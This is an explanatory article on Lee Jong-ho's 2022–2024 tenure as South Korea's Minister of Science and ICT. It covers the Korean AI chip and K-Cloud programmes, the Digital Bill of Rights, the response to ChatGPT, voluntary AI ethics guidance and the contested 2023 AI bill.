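# Lee Jong-ho as South Korea's Minister of Science and ICT: AI policy from 2022 to 2024

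## A chip engineer as minister, and his programme for Korean AI chips

Lee Jong-ho, born in 1966, is a South Korean electronic engineer who served as President Yoon Suk-yeol's first Minister of Science and ICT (information and communications technology), from 10 May 2022 to 16 August 2024. His term included a programme to put Korean AI chips into Korean data centres, a charter called the Digital Bill of Rights, the government's response to ChatGPT, an AI bill that failed, and the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. The chip programme came first and was closest to his own field.

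Lee became known for his work on transistors, the switches that make up a chip. According to his official biography, the IAEA's *H.E. Dr Lee Jong-ho*, he developed the bulk FinFET in 2001 with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). In a FinFET, the channel that carries the current stands up from the surface like a fin. The gate, which turns the current on and off, wraps around three sides of the channel, so less current leaks when the switch is off. Lee's version uses a fin carved from an ordinary ("bulk") silicon wafer, which made the design practical to mass-produce. He became a professor at Seoul National University in 2009, Asia Economy reported, and later ran its semiconductor research centre.

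Yoon nominated Lee in April 2022. Kim's *Korea Bets on 'Bandochae'* (the Korean word for semiconductors) presented the choice as a wager on one industry. Before the confirmation hearing, critics said that Lee, a semiconductor specialist, lacked the experience to cover the whole of science and technology, according to Cha's *Minister Nominee Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*. The lawmaker Cho Seung-rae also raised a possible conflict of interest, because KAIST, which the ministry oversees, was in a lawsuit with its own patent-management company over $24 million in royalties for bulk FinFET. Lee replied that he was an inventor with a share of the income and not a party to the case, according to Asia Economy's *'Semiconductor Expert' Candidate Lee Jong-ho Explains Patent Disputes, CB, and Myopia Allegations*.

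The science ministry funds research and handles telecoms and most AI policy. *Every Step of Yoon's Journey Sparks 'Heartthrob'* (Kim, Lim and Kang) lists a rocket launch, a heavy-ion accelerator, the price of 5G plans and the conduct of Google's app store among the matters facing the new minister. The ministry shares its powers over chips with the trade ministry. *AI-반도체 이니셔티브(안)* (관계부처 합동, 2024), a joint plan of several ministries, assigns most of the research on processors and memory to the science ministry, and company-led packaging research and the commercialisation of devices to the trade ministry. A large project must also pass a preliminary feasibility study, an official review that can cut its budget, and a new law needs the National Assembly's approval.

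### The bet on memory

Most AI runs on graphics processors (GPUs), a market dominated by the American company Nvidia. A GPU can do many kinds of calculation, and a great many at once. An NPU (neural processing unit) is more specialised. Its circuits do little except the multiplying and adding that neural networks consist of, so it can usually finish the same work on less electricity. Training a large model means adjusting billions of numbers over weeks, on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Korean start-ups designed their NPUs for inference, which is running the finished model to answer a user. Inference is a smaller and more regular task than training, so the NPU's narrower range matters less.

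PIM (processing in memory) is a more radical idea. In an ordinary computer, numbers have to move between the processor and a separate memory. With a large AI model, moving them can take more time and energy than the arithmetic itself, a problem engineers call the von Neumann bottleneck. A PIM chip does part of the arithmetic inside the memory, so fewer numbers have to move.

Korea had an obvious reason to like this. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix gave the country 56 per cent of the world market for memory chips, but it had only 3 per cent of the market for system chips, the category that includes AI processors, according to ministry figures in Daum News' *800 billion won of Korean taxpayer money going into AI chips*. Catching Nvidia at GPUs from 3 per cent looked hopeless. If computing moved into the memory, though, the contest would move to ground that Korean companies already held. Lee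 said in June 2022 that PIM could eventually take the place of NPUs, and he called it an "unexplored" field in which Korea could "grasp technological sovereignty", as Daum News' *Govt. unveils W1tr spending package for AI chip dominance* records. The NPU was the product for now, and PIM was the reason to think that Korea might win later. (The later part depended on a kind of chip that hardly anyone was yet using.)

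### From a field visit to K-Cloud

On 24 May 2022, two weeks into the job, Lee made his first field visit, to FuriosaAI, a Seoul start-up that designs NPUs but does not manufacture them. Its chief executive, Baek Jun-ho, asked for steady public investment in chip manufacturing and for a government test bed where AI chips could be proven, according to Lim's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*. Much of the programme that followed addressed the second request. A test bed gives a start-up the first installation it cannot otherwise get, because data-centre operators will not buy a processor that no other data centre has run.

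The first plan came on 27 June. Cha reported in *1 Trillion Investment in AI Semiconductors* that the government would spend 1.02 trillion won (about $795 million) on AI chip research over five years and train 7,000 specialists, with the science and trade ministries sharing the cost. Three universities would open joint undergraduate majors and three would open graduate schools. Samsung and SK Hynix would advise the academic teams working on PIM. In 2023 the ministry would equip a data centre with Korean NPUs and let AI developers use it for free.

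Lee inherited a good deal of the plan's headline 1.02 trillion won in research money. The biggest item, a programme for next-generation chips worth 1.01 trillion won over its lifetime, runs from 2020 to 2029, so it began under the previous government (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2022). A second item, for processing-in-memory (PIM) chips, is worth 402.7 billion won. Together the two exceed the headline figure, so it must count only parts of them. The programme's dates come from a machine-translated copy of the ministry's announcement. That copy also gives the research money as 5 trillion won, but this is a translation error, since the component sums on the same page are ten times larger than their own total.

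His own addition was K-Cloud, which he announced on 12 December 2022. About forty companies and institutes joined a K-Cloud Alliance the same day. The ministry would put 826.2 billion won into NPU and PIM development from 2023 to 2030, in three stages. Improved NPUs would go into data centres by 2025. By 2028 engineers would combine NPUs with PIM built on DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. By 2030 they would have PIM built on non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power and should use very little when running. *80% of Korea's data centers to use homegrown AI semiconductors by 2030* (Lee, 2022) reports that Korean chips were to take 23 per cent of the domestic data-centre market by 2025 and 80 per cent by 2030.

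In June 2023, Lee announced demonstration data centres for the test bed, with a total capacity of 39.9 petaflops, double the original plan (one petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second). FuriosaAI, Rebellions and Sapeon would supply the NPUs. NHN Cloud would host more than 22 petaflops and KT Cloud 8.9, with Naver Cloud as the third operator, according to Asia Economy's *Government Launches 'K-Cloud Project' in Full Swing*. The ministry set aside 100 billion won for this stage up to 2025.

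The demonstration centres have a combined capacity of 39.9 petaflops. The joint plan of April 2024 has a target of 512 teraflops, or about half a petaflop, for a single Korean inference chip by 2026, so about 78 such chips would match all the centres together. That capacity is enough to show that the hardware works and to find the bugs in its software, but it is a very small start towards the goal of 23 per cent of the national market two years later.

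In January 2024 Lee told reporters that "K-Cloud is a content I personally proposed", as translated in Asia Economy's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of Science and Technology*. He argued that cloud hardware uses a great deal of energy, and said that as a researcher on low-power chips he had thought a cloud running on them could compete. He added that carbon neutrality required low-power AI chips. The ministers' statement at the AI Seoul Summit that May also mentioned low-power chips. Lee's own statement is the only evidence that he proposed K-Cloud, but it is easy to believe because the reasoning fits his background as a transistor engineer. His claim covers only the cloud part of the policy. The joint plan of April 2024 lists a national strategy for AI chips from October 2020, well before he took office.

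That plan, the AI-Semiconductor Initiative, was the last and widest version of the programme. The government adopted it on 25 April 2024, with nine technical tasks that ranged from PIM and advanced packaging to AI safety and "K-Cloud 2.0". The goal was for Korea to be first in the world in low-power AI chips and third in AI overall by 2027. A National AI Committee directly under the president would oversee the effort from June, according to Asia Economy's *National Artificial Intelligence Committee Launches in June*. The president's office was now backing Lee's field, but it was also moving coordination above his ministry. In the plan, the government acknowledged that Korean AI technology was at 89.1 per cent of the American level in 2021 and 88.9 per cent in 2022, and that the gap had begun to widen again with generative AI.

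### What the feasibility study cut

The 826.2 billion won plan of December 2022 was for developing chips. A data centre also needs fast links between the chips, and software that lets programmers use them without rewriting all their code. Nvidia has both, in its NVLink connections and its CUDA programming platform, and they keep customers loyal at least as much as its GPUs do. The ministry therefore planned a second project to build Korean equivalents. Only this project had to go through a feasibility study, and the cut that followed did not affect the 826.2 billion won plan.

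| K-Cloud technology project | Requested | Approved in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 940.5 billion won | 403.1 billion won |
| State money | 799.4 billion won | 342.6 billion won |
| Private money | 141.1 billion won | 60.4 billion won |
| Period | 2025–2031 | 2025–2030 |

The approved budget for the K-Cloud project was 537.4 billion won, or 57 per cent, less than requested. The project was also shortened from seven years to six, so its annual budget fell by half, from about 134 billion won to 67 billion. Lee welcomed the approval and promised "a sustainable AI ecosystem", according to Asia Economy's *K-Cloud Project Utilizing Korean AI Semiconductors Passes Preliminary Feasibility Study* (2024), which does not mention the larger request.

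The reasons came out the following year in Asia Economy's *"Replacing GPUs Is Not Easy"...57% Budget Cut for Domestic AI Semiconductor Project*. The reviewers, at the Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP), agreed that Korea needed a way out of the GPU-centred cloud. Their main objection was that the ministry had promised to double training efficiency without a plan to obtain chips that could train. They found little evidence that the two leading Korean designs, Rebellions' Rebel and FuriosaAI's Renegade, were good enough for training. PIM chips were still in testing, so their supply was uncertain. Sixty-three companies had sent letters saying they wanted to take part, but none had committed any money.

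The objection about training seems to me the stronger one, and the ministries' own papers make it look more serious. The Initiative of April 2024 lists a 4-petaflop Korean training processor among its targets for 2026, so officials knew that they needed one, yet KISTEP could not see how the proposal would produce it. The complaint about private money had less effect on the result, since the reviewers shrank the project but left private firms' share of the cost at 15 per cent.

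The 2022 target of 80 per cent Korean chips and the 2024 target of 20 per cent measure different things, so they do not show that the target collapsed. The 80 per cent was the planned Korean share of AI chips in Korean data centres. The 20 per cent is a "localisation rate", which the Initiative defines in one place as the Korean share of the core technology in a data centre, which was to rise from 1 per cent to 20, and in another simply as the localisation of data centres. A data centre could use mostly Korean chips and still score low if the links, the software and the cloud platform were foreign. The reviewers did not impose the lower figure, which was already in the April document alongside the full request for 940.5 billion won.

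Still, the change of measure was convenient, because a 23 per cent market share by 2025 looked unlikely from a starting point of 1 per cent. The list of targets at the end of the Initiative includes no market share.

### Korean NPUs in 2025 and 2026

After Lee left office, the state kept paying for Korean NPUs but spent far more on GPUs. In May 2025 the ministry offered 32.2 billion won to bring Korean AI chips to market sooner, under the Ministry of Science and ICT's *2025년도 과학기술정보통신부 『AI반도체 조기 상용화 및 AX 실증지원』사업 통합 공고* (2025). Two months later it announced it would buy 13,000 GPUs for about 1.46 trillion won, according to the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). That is over three and a half times the total approved budget of the K-Cloud technology project. Naver Cloud and NHN Cloud, two of the three companies that host the GPUs, had also hosted the demonstration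 NPUs.

The government has continued to include Korean chips in plans for its largest project, the National AI Computing Center. In April 2025 it aimed for them to make up as much as 50 per cent of the centre by 2030, according to 관계부처 합동's *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (2025). Han reported in the newspaper E-Daily that construction began in August 2026 and that the centre is due to have room for 15,000 advanced AI chips by 2028.

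The demonstrations ran to the end of 2025. 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 국산 클라우드-NPU 연합 생태계 본궤도…정부 육성정책 결실 맺나*, describes a translation chatbot for foreign workers on FuriosaAI chips and a platform for diagnosing brain disease on Rebellions chips. The article gives 19.95 petaflops for the three-year project, exactly half of what Lee had announced, and separately more than 22 petaflops for NHN Cloud under K-Cloud. NHN took part in both, so the two figures may overlap, and it is unclear whether capacity ever reached the full 39.9 petaflops. More importantly, cloud companies learned to run the chips. In spring 2026 Gabia and KT Cloud began to rent out Rebellions NPUs as an ordinary product, and people in the industry told 한 that experience from the demonstrations had made this possible.

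The chips now have customers, most of them Korean. FuriosaAI put Renegade into mass production in January 2026, and Samsung SDS and LG AI Research use it in commercial services, according to 권 (2026), in *퓨리오사AI, 싱가포르 법인 설립…RNGD 아태 공략 본격화*. The telecoms company KT sells a server that pairs a Rebellions chip with its own language model, according to International Business Times' *Korea's First Sovereign AI Appliance Ships* (2026). The government has also decided to run some of its civil servants' AI tools on Korean NPUs and compare the cost and performance with GPUs, as 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도*, reported in September. The best foreign order so far is from the Japanese company ai&, which plans to install 100 or more Rebellions systems in Tokyo, starting with a smaller delivery, according to 권 (2026), in *리벨리온, 日 ai&와 맞손…도쿄 데이터센터에 '리벨랙' 100대 이상 공급 추진*. Chiang (2026),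 in *South Korean NPU startups face validation hurdle in push for global sales*, still counted the lack of experience at scale as a major obstacle to winning customers abroad.

Of KISTEP's doubts, the one about money now looks weakest. *Rebellions CEO Sunghyun Park bets Korea’s sovereign AI push will pay off* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Rebellions, which merged with Sapeon in 2024, raised $400 million in March 2026 and is worth $2.3 billion. At recent exchange rates, that round exceeds the whole approved budget of the K-Cloud technology project. But a state fund, the Korea National Growth Fund, co-led the round, and Park describes officials who picked his company and then lined up its suppliers and customers: "We need one champion". Investors will now put money into Korean AI chips, at least alongside the government, but that is weaker than the independent commitment KISTEP had looked for.

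There is little evidence yet on PIM. The products Korean cloud companies brought to market in 2026 are NPUs, and DRAM-based PIM is due by 2028 under the K-Cloud timetable.

The reviewers were right about training. Rebellions and FuriosaAI both sell chips for inference, and the state bought GPUs for large-scale training. Defenders of the programme can fairly answer that the market has moved towards inference since 2024, so a country can build a good business without a training chip. I would accept that as a defence of the companies, but it is a weaker defence of a project that aimed to replace GPUs in Korean data centres. *Nvidia teams up with SK Telecom and Rebellions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the three companies agreed in November 2026 to develop inference systems together. Those systems will put the Korean NPUs in the same racks as Nvidia's GPUs.

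## The Digital Bill of Rights

The ministry published the Digital Bill of Rights, formally the Charter on the Values and Principles of a Digital Society of Mutual Prosperity, on 25 September 2023. It began with President Yoon, who set the theme in a series of speeches. Public research institutes prepared the draft, and Vice Minister Park Yoon-kyu presented the text. Lee headed the ministry throughout, but his own part was largest after publication, when he had to get the other ministries to act on the charter.

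### From a speech to a charter

In September 2022 Yoon called for a "new digital order" in a speech at New York University. He argued that digital technology now ran through politics, the economy and culture, so countries needed new rules to protect freedom, solidarity and human rights. The ministry's official commentary on the charter, *디지털 권리장전 해설서* (2024), traces it to this speech. The government's Korea Digital Strategy, which followed the speech, included a digital bill of rights among its tasks. On 30 November Park led a meeting of officials and experts on the idea, as Lim reported in *Protecting Citizens' Fundamental Rights in the Digital Age*. One expert said that such a document would not be binding but could guide lawmakers. In January 2023 Yoon promised the charter at Davos.

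The ministry set up a consultative body that March, with experts and associations for older people, disabled people and consumers. Yeom Jae-ho, the president of Taejae University, chaired it. In early May the ministry took a cross-government plan to the cabinet. Asia Business Daily's *Will AI Copyright Be Recognized* lists the disputes that officials had in mind, including the use of copyrighted and personal data to train AI, students' use of AI in reports and tests, a tax on robots that replace workers, and liability for accidents with self-driving cars. The charter would supply common principles for each ministry to apply in its own field. Lee called a digital order "essential" and promised enough public debate.

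Three public institutes, including the National Information Society Agency (NIA), worked out the draft's basic direction. They presented it to the consultative body at a meeting in July, where Park again spoke for the ministry, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds Meeting*.

The phrase "digital society of mutual prosperity" came from a study that began in 2021, before Yoon took office. Its researchers described four possible futures, based on whether society favoured innovation or stability and whether many people or only a few benefited, and asked the public to choose one. According to the ministry's commentary, 62.3 per cent chose mutual prosperity and 27.4 per cent chose a society that put safety and equality ahead of innovation. The result is not very surprising, since mutual prosperity was the only option that offered both rapid innovation and shared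 benefits.

Yoon returned to New York University on 21 September 2023 and set out five principles: freedom and rights, fair access and opportunity, safety and trust, innovation, and human welfare. In *Keynote address by President Yoon Suk Yeol*, Yoon (2023) said the charter would be the international community's "compass". Four days later the ministry presented the text at a cabinet meeting that Yoon chaired. According to Asia Business Daily's *Government Announces 'Digital Bill of Rights'*, Yoon told all ministries to prepare AI and digital plans for their own areas, and Park held the press conference.

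### The text

The first chapter contains the five principles, one to an article. Each of the other chapters develops one of them.

| Chapter | Articles | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic principles | 1–5 | Freedom, fairness, safety, innovation, solidarity |
| 2. Freedom and rights | 6–11 | Access, expression, diversity, personal data, non-digital alternatives, work and rest |
| 3. Fair access and opportunity | 12–16 | Competition, digital assets, digital literacy, access to data, social safety nets |
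| 4. Safety and trust | 17–21 | Ethical development, risks, privacy, false and harmful content, children |
| 5. Innovation | 22–25 | Freedom to innovate, better regulation, state support, settling conflicts |
| 6. Human welfare | 26–28 | Sustainability, the gap between countries, international norms |

Many of the articles apply to AI without naming it. Article 17 is about developing and using technology responsibly and ethically. Article 18 covers preventing and managing digital risks, and people's access to clear information about them. Under Article 9, people can see, correct, delete and transfer the data that others hold about them. According to Digital Watch's *South Korea's Digital Bill of Right*, Article 13 protects digital assets that someone has invested money or effort in, and provides for fair contracts when people trade them. Article 10 gives people a right to ask for a non-digital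 alternative in public services. In *South Korea*, Park, Chae and Mok, three lawyers at the Korean firm Lee & Ko, suggest that a broad reading of this right would let people ask public bodies for a decision made without AI.

Two of these interests can conflict. Suppose a company trains an image generator on an illustrator's pictures. Article 13 protects the pictures because the illustrator put effort into them, but it also seems to protect the company's data set because the company put money into it. The charter has no rule for deciding between them. Yoon's speech had the same problem. He wanted just compensation for people who invest in data, but he also described digital data and information as "public goods" to which everyone should have fair access.

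Copyright was on the ministry's list of disputes in May, but the charter does not settle it. When reporters asked about works made by AI, Park called them "a different issue from the Digital Bill of Rights". He said the culture ministry was reviewing whether training on protected works infringes copyright and whether the output can be copyrighted. He also said there were no concrete discussions yet about a single body to lead digital policy across the ministries. The charter's principles therefore covered disputes that the science ministry often had no power to resolve.

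### Legal force and criticism

The charter did not go through the National Assembly and does not bind companies or individuals, The Washington Times (2023) reported from a briefing Park gave on 6 October. Park hoped lawmakers and companies would use it as a foundation, much as judges use the constitution, according to Lee Jae-lim in *Gov't hopes 'Digital Bill of Rights' will set global standard*.

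That comparison overstates the charter's legal force, because no court can strike down a law for violating the charter, as South Korea's Constitutional Court can when a law violates the constitution. Park was more accurate when he told the foreign reporters that a society also needs norms other than laws, such as ethics.

The New York Sun's *'Digital Bill of Rights' Eyed by South Korea* objected that the language was too "high-flown" to serve as a practical standard that countries and companies could agree on. The illustrator's case supports this objection. When a principle supports both sides of a dispute, officials can use it to identify what to consider but not to decide who should win.

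The political scientist Jo (2024) argued in *The New Social Contract and the Digital Bill of Rights* that Korean law and the constitution already covered the main rights in the charter, and that the government never explained what gap the charter would fill. Jo also thought that officials had written it too quickly and from the top down. Canada held 30 discussions around the country over four months in 2018 before issuing its own charter. The Korean ministry held 14 meetings and ran an online forum, but Jo saw little sign that the people affected had shaped the result. The government also put off its survey of how ministries were handling digital problems until after it had written the principles.

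The complaint about timing is only partly fair, since the ministry collected about 90 specific issues during drafting. The complaint about repetition is harder to answer. Since March 2024, for example, the Personal Information Protection Act has given people a right to refuse important decisions made entirely by a computer, and the charter adds nothing they could use to do so.

A binding charter also has problems. Portugal passed one as a law in 2021 and had to amend it the following year, after critics said parliament had not properly debated its article on disinformation. There was a reasonable case for agreeing on principles first and legislating later, provided the laws came. Park said they would, and the ministry planned five framework acts, on AI, the metaverse, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and data. He expected the AI law before the end of 2023, but the bill lapsed in May 2024.

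### Digital access, from article to law

Digital inclusion is a better test of Park's answer, because the digital inclusion law did pass. Article 6 of the charter says everyone should have a stable network connection and be able to use digital services anywhere without discrimination. In South Korea the obstacle is often a kiosk, the touch screen that has replaced the cashier in many shops and restaurants. A wheelchair user may not be able to reach the screen, and a blind customer cannot read it. These customers cannot enforce Article 6 against anyone.

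The National Assembly passed the Digital Inclusion Act on 26 December 2024, four months after Lee left office. It took effect on 22 January 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea set to enforce law to promote inclusive use of AI* (2026). Companies that make or rent out kiosks must take reasonable steps to make them usable, such as adding adjustable height, voice guidance and braille. If they do not, the science minister can order them to correct the fault, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kiosk Usage Becomes More Convenient*.

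The act also extended the right to support, previously limited to disabled and older people, to anyone who has trouble with digital technology. The state must designate centres that teach digital skills. According to Sohn in *Republic of Korea*, products can be certified as accessible, and the law encourages public bodies to buy certified products first. The law firm Shin & Kim adds that the government will assess how new services and products affect digital inclusion.

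Shops have a separate duty to install accessible kiosks, which predates the charter and comes from a 2021 amendment to the disability discrimination law. Asia Business Daily's *A 30 Million Won Fine for Stores Without Installation* gives 28 January 2026 as the deadline for replacing existing kiosks. The Digital Inclusion Act extended responsibility to suppliers, which is an improvement because shops can't install accessible kiosks unless someone makes them.

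*A Preliminary Evaluation of the Digital Inclusion Act*, a study of what the law means for disabled people, found progress on access, training and public services. It also found that the duties on private companies were too weak and that the law had no mechanism for redress. The minister can order a manufacturer to fix its kiosks, but the act provides no remedy for customers who were unable to use them.

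A law followed 15 months after the charter and is far more concrete than Article 6, but it is much less clear that the charter caused it. The government had been working on the digital divide for two decades, passing its first law on the subject in 2001 and adopting a digital inclusion strategy in 2020. MLex reported that lawmakers put the new act together from an existing law on "intelligent informatization" and three new bills. The charter probably helped to keep the subject on the agenda. The problem remained after the law's first months. In September 2026, AFP's *South Korea aims to save seniors lost in digital age* (2026) still described the country's digital divide as one of the starkest.

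### Lee's follow-up and the charter after Yoon

In October 2023, Lee chaired a meeting of 24 ministries. His officials shared their list of about 90 issues, according to Asia Business Daily's *Discussion on Establishing a 'New Digital Order' Gains Momentum*. Each ministry was to add its own issues and report what it was already doing about them, and the government would repeat the process every year.

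The joint action plan followed in 2024. It was meant to separate urgent tasks from those that needed more research or public debate, and to turn the findings into changes in law and policy. Lee could organise this work but not decide its results. According to a notice at the front of his ministry's commentary, the book does not fix policy on any particular issue, and the ministry responsible for each field would work out the legal changes. The culture ministry, for example, remained responsible for copyright.

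He also had to promote the charter abroad. The ministry wanted the charter's contents included in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement then under negotiation, and scheduled a workshop on digital rights with the OECD for 6 November 2023. In his foreword to the commentary, Lee wrote that the UN, the OECD and Britain's AI summit had all given the charter substantial attention. The OECD's website on public-sector innovation hosts a copy of the commentary.

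These organisations paid attention to the charter, but its influence on the texts they adopted is harder to show. The charter and the UN's work on digital cooperation have inclusion, human rights and trust in common, but a UN panel had recommended all three in 2019, as Jo notes. South Korea also led a resolution on new technologies and human rights at the UN Human Rights Council in July 2023, two months before the charter existed. Korean officials may simply have drawn on ideas already common at the UN.

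In South Korea, Microsoft organised a white paper on the country's AI governance around the charter's five principles, with support from NIA. Microsoft's *New Digital Order* (2024) also proposed Article 28, on international norms, as a basis for cooperation on the safety of the most advanced AI. The company said its own principles "closely align" with the charter. This was good publicity for the ministry, but it also suggests that the charter required little beyond what a large AI company was already willing to promise.

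After the change of government in 2025, the charter was remembered mainly as an event in the history of digital inclusion. Jeong (2025), in a presentation on the UN Development Programme's website, placed it in a period of "transition" from 2020 to 2023, before the Digital Inclusion Act. The issues it addressed have received more lasting attention than the charter itself. In *AI 격차가 삶의 격차로 이어질 수도…NIA, 법제도 개선 논의*, 김 (2026) reported that NIA, which had helped to draft the charter, held a discussion in Seoul in November 2026 on changing the law to protect AI users from harm and narrow the gaps in access to AI.

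## The response to ChatGPT and the AI bill that failed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks before Lee announced K-Cloud. On 8 March 2023, he met officials and company heads in Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul, to discuss Korea's response. He said ChatGPT was "nothing new" because it came from training a hyperscale model (the government's term for a very large one) with a lot of data and computing power. But it had gained 100 million users in under three months, and Lee promised a hyperscale AI policy before the end of March, as Baek reported in *Gov't to reveal policy measure for hyperscale AI industry*.

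The company heads sounded more worried. Kim Yoo-won of Naver Cloud said that Korean and English had stayed largely separate in web search but that the gap was closing in AI. Naver runs Korea's most popular search engine, so it had a lot to lose if foreign models became equally good in Korean. Baek Sang-yeop of Kakao Enterprise warned that foreign companies might help Korean firms at first and then raise their prices "to levels we cannot follow". He asked the state to support large GPU installations for training models and to help start-ups with little money use them, according to Asia Economy's *The Shock Brought by ChatGPT... Government Launches National Response*.

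Naver and Kakao were developing their own models, so both stood to gain from public money, but the point about prices still holds for their customers. A hospital that builds its software around a foreign model has little bargaining power when the price goes up, unless a Korean model is good enough to replace it.

### The plans and the money

The plan came out on 14 April, two weeks late, with 390.1 billion won for 2023. Because language models have far less Korean text than English to learn from, the ministry planned to build 130 collections of Korean text by 2027. It also planned to build 200 sets of specialised training data, some of them in Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern languages for companies that wanted to sell in those regions.

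Researchers would work on these models' known weaknesses, including false answers, bias, out-of-date information and poor reasoning about cause and effect. Asia Economy's *Government Invests 390.1 Billion Won in Super Large AI* reports 265.5 billion won for the basic research, but that money covers 2022 to 2026, so only part of it can belong to the 2023 total. Five flagship projects would build AI tools for law, medicine, psychological counselling, culture and the arts, and academic research.

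The plan only partly met Kakao's request. The ministry offered companies the use of models and computing power, but the hardware it singled out, K-Cloud, used chips that were not designed for training. The ministry did not make its large purchase of GPUs until 2025.

Lee wanted Korea to start with countries that do not speak English and to become the world's best in specialised fields, above all medicine, because he did not expect it to beat the American companies at everything. He argued that Korea had digitised its medical data earlier than other countries and that such data was "a very important pillar" of a hyperscale model, according to Asia Economy's *Minister of Science and ICT*.

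The argument about data is better than the one about language, which Kim had already weakened in March. Hospital records are not on the public internet, so a foreign company cannot simply collect them. But they describe Korean patients and the practices of Korean hospitals, so they are more useful for leading at home than globally. They are also sensitive personal data. Since 2020 Korean law has let companies process pseudonymised data without consent for scientific research, but a commercial product does not automatically count as research. The National Assembly passed a broader rule, for AI development in the public interest, only in August 2026, according to *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), an announcement by the country's privacy regulator, the PIPC.

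Lee presented the next plan on 13 September 2023. Several ministries would together spend 909 billion won in 2024 to spread AI through welfare, health care, education, industry and public administration. Korean researchers would also start joint projects with universities in the United States, Canada and the European Union. The plan shifted the emphasis from helping companies build models to giving them customers. Asia Economy's *Promoting Industry Growth through 'Nationwide AI Normalization'* quotes Lee as saying that the policy would create "large-scale demand".

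On 4 April 2024 the ministry launched an AI strategy council of 23 private experts and officials from seven ministries and agencies. Lee chaired it jointly with Yeom Jae-ho, who had also led the consultative body on the Digital Bill of Rights. The ministry told the council that AI could be worth 310 trillion won a year to the economy by 2026, an estimate it had made with the consultancy Bain & Company. The estimate depended on the whole economy adopting AI successfully, so it gives little indication of what the government's own projects would achieve.

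At the same time the ministry announced 69 projects for 2024, worth 710.2 billion won. The largest share, 288.1 billion, was for factories, farms and professional services such as law. Another 230.9 billion would go to AI skills and to infrastructure for safe AI, and 115.7 billion to public administration. Care, health, education and other parts of daily life received 75.5 billion, about a tenth of the total, although Lee said he wanted citizens to feel the results quickly. (The English text of Smart City Korea's *Government launches 'AI Strategy Highest Level Council'* scrambles several of these sums, but the four parts add up to the total.)

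The 909 billion won and 710.2 billion won figures are probably for the same programme. Both are for 2024 and cover daily life, workplaces and public administration, so adding them together would count many projects twice. If they are the same, the programme's funding fell by more than a fifth between September and April. The 390.1 billion won was separate funding for 2023, mainly for developing hyperscale AI, so the rise to 909 billion won does not mean that support for Korean models more than doubled.

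### Ethics and reliability

South Korea had a public scandal over a chatbot before ChatGPT. In December 2020 the start-up ScatterLab released Lee Luda, which had the persona of a 20-year-old student and drew its replies from real conversations. Within a month it attracted hundreds of thousands of users, but it also made abusive remarks about women and minorities and disclosed personal data. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), a history of Korean AI governance, recounts that the privacy regulator fined ScatterLab in April 2021 for using people's messages without proper consent. The regulator had no comparable rule for the abusive remarks.

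The ministry responded to that gap with guidance. Its AI ethics standards of December 2020 are not legally binding and have three principles and ten requirements, including privacy, safety and transparency. In February 2022, three months before Lee took office, the ministry added a checklist and a development guide, according to a 2023 note by Shin & Kim. People who plan or run an AI service use the checklist to judge their own work against the standards, and the guide gives developers technical requirements, but both are voluntary.

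Lee's ministry extended this approach. Vice Minister Park Yoon-kyu held a meeting on AI ethics in May 2023, where officials described versions of the guide for public services, medicine and self-driving cars, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds Meeting to Ensure AI Ethics*. The April plan also included a data set for detecting harmful or unethical output and factual distortions. In September Lee added a system for outside institutions to test AI services for major risks. He also said new research on false answers, bias and harmful language would begin in 2024, so part of the research promised in April had yet to start.

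Outside testing would have been the biggest improvement, because a company that fills in its own checklist has a reason to rate itself generously. The AI Basic Act later gave certification a basis in law but kept it voluntary. In May 2023 a lawmaker proposed requiring producers to label content made with AI, but the general duty to label came with the same Act.

Voluntary rules made some sense in 2023 because nobody yet had good tests for a model like ChatGPT, and officials can revise a checklist much faster than a law. But guidance works best on companies that already want to follow it. Naver and LG, which both spoke at the May meeting, had already published their own principles by then. ScatterLab wrote its ethics principles and built an abuse filter after the scandal and the fine, more than a year after the government issued its standards.

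### The 2023 AI bill

Lawmakers began filing competing AI bills in July 2020, before ChatGPT was released. One, from July 2021, mostly promoted the industry and included only a request that developers "endeavor" to make AI trustworthy. A second, from November 2021, set binding duties for "high-risk" AI, including systems used for hiring, loan ratings, border control and criminal investigation. A third, filed on 7 December 2022, kept the high-risk category but weakened the duties. A National Assembly committee merged these and other proposals, and the combined bill cleared a committee stage on 14 February 2023, three weeks before the meeting in Pangyo.

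The bill would have created a national AI plan, renewed every three years, and an AI committee to guide it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Act Fostering the AI Industry*, it also contained ethical principles, requirements for high-risk AI and a rule allowing companies to develop AI without prior government approval.

The dispute centred on that rule. Its supporters called it "allow first, regulate later", wording they took from a 2018 law on government regulation. Under the rule, a company that made a program for ranking job applicants could start selling it at once, and officials would step in only if a problem appeared, such as the program marking women down. This works well for products whose faults are easy to see, but rejected applicants will rarely find out why a program ranked them low, so officials might never learn of the problem.

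Civil society groups opposed the bill on these grounds. Oh Byoung-il, the president of the digital rights group Jinbonet, wrote for APC, an international network of such groups, that the bill had no obligations or penalties to control the risks of AI and no remedies for people it harmed. 120 organisations had asked in 2021 for a national supervisor, risk assessments and a way to obtain redress. The groups also had a reason to doubt the ministry as a regulator, because it and the justice ministry had given a private company facial data on 170 million Koreans and foreigners, without their consent, for an airport immigration system. By November 2023 the groups were drafting their own bill.

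The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, objected in July 2023. As Park and colleagues summarise the criticism, it was inconsistent to write a law to guard against the risks of AI and then tolerate those risks by regulating afterwards or leaving out sanctions.

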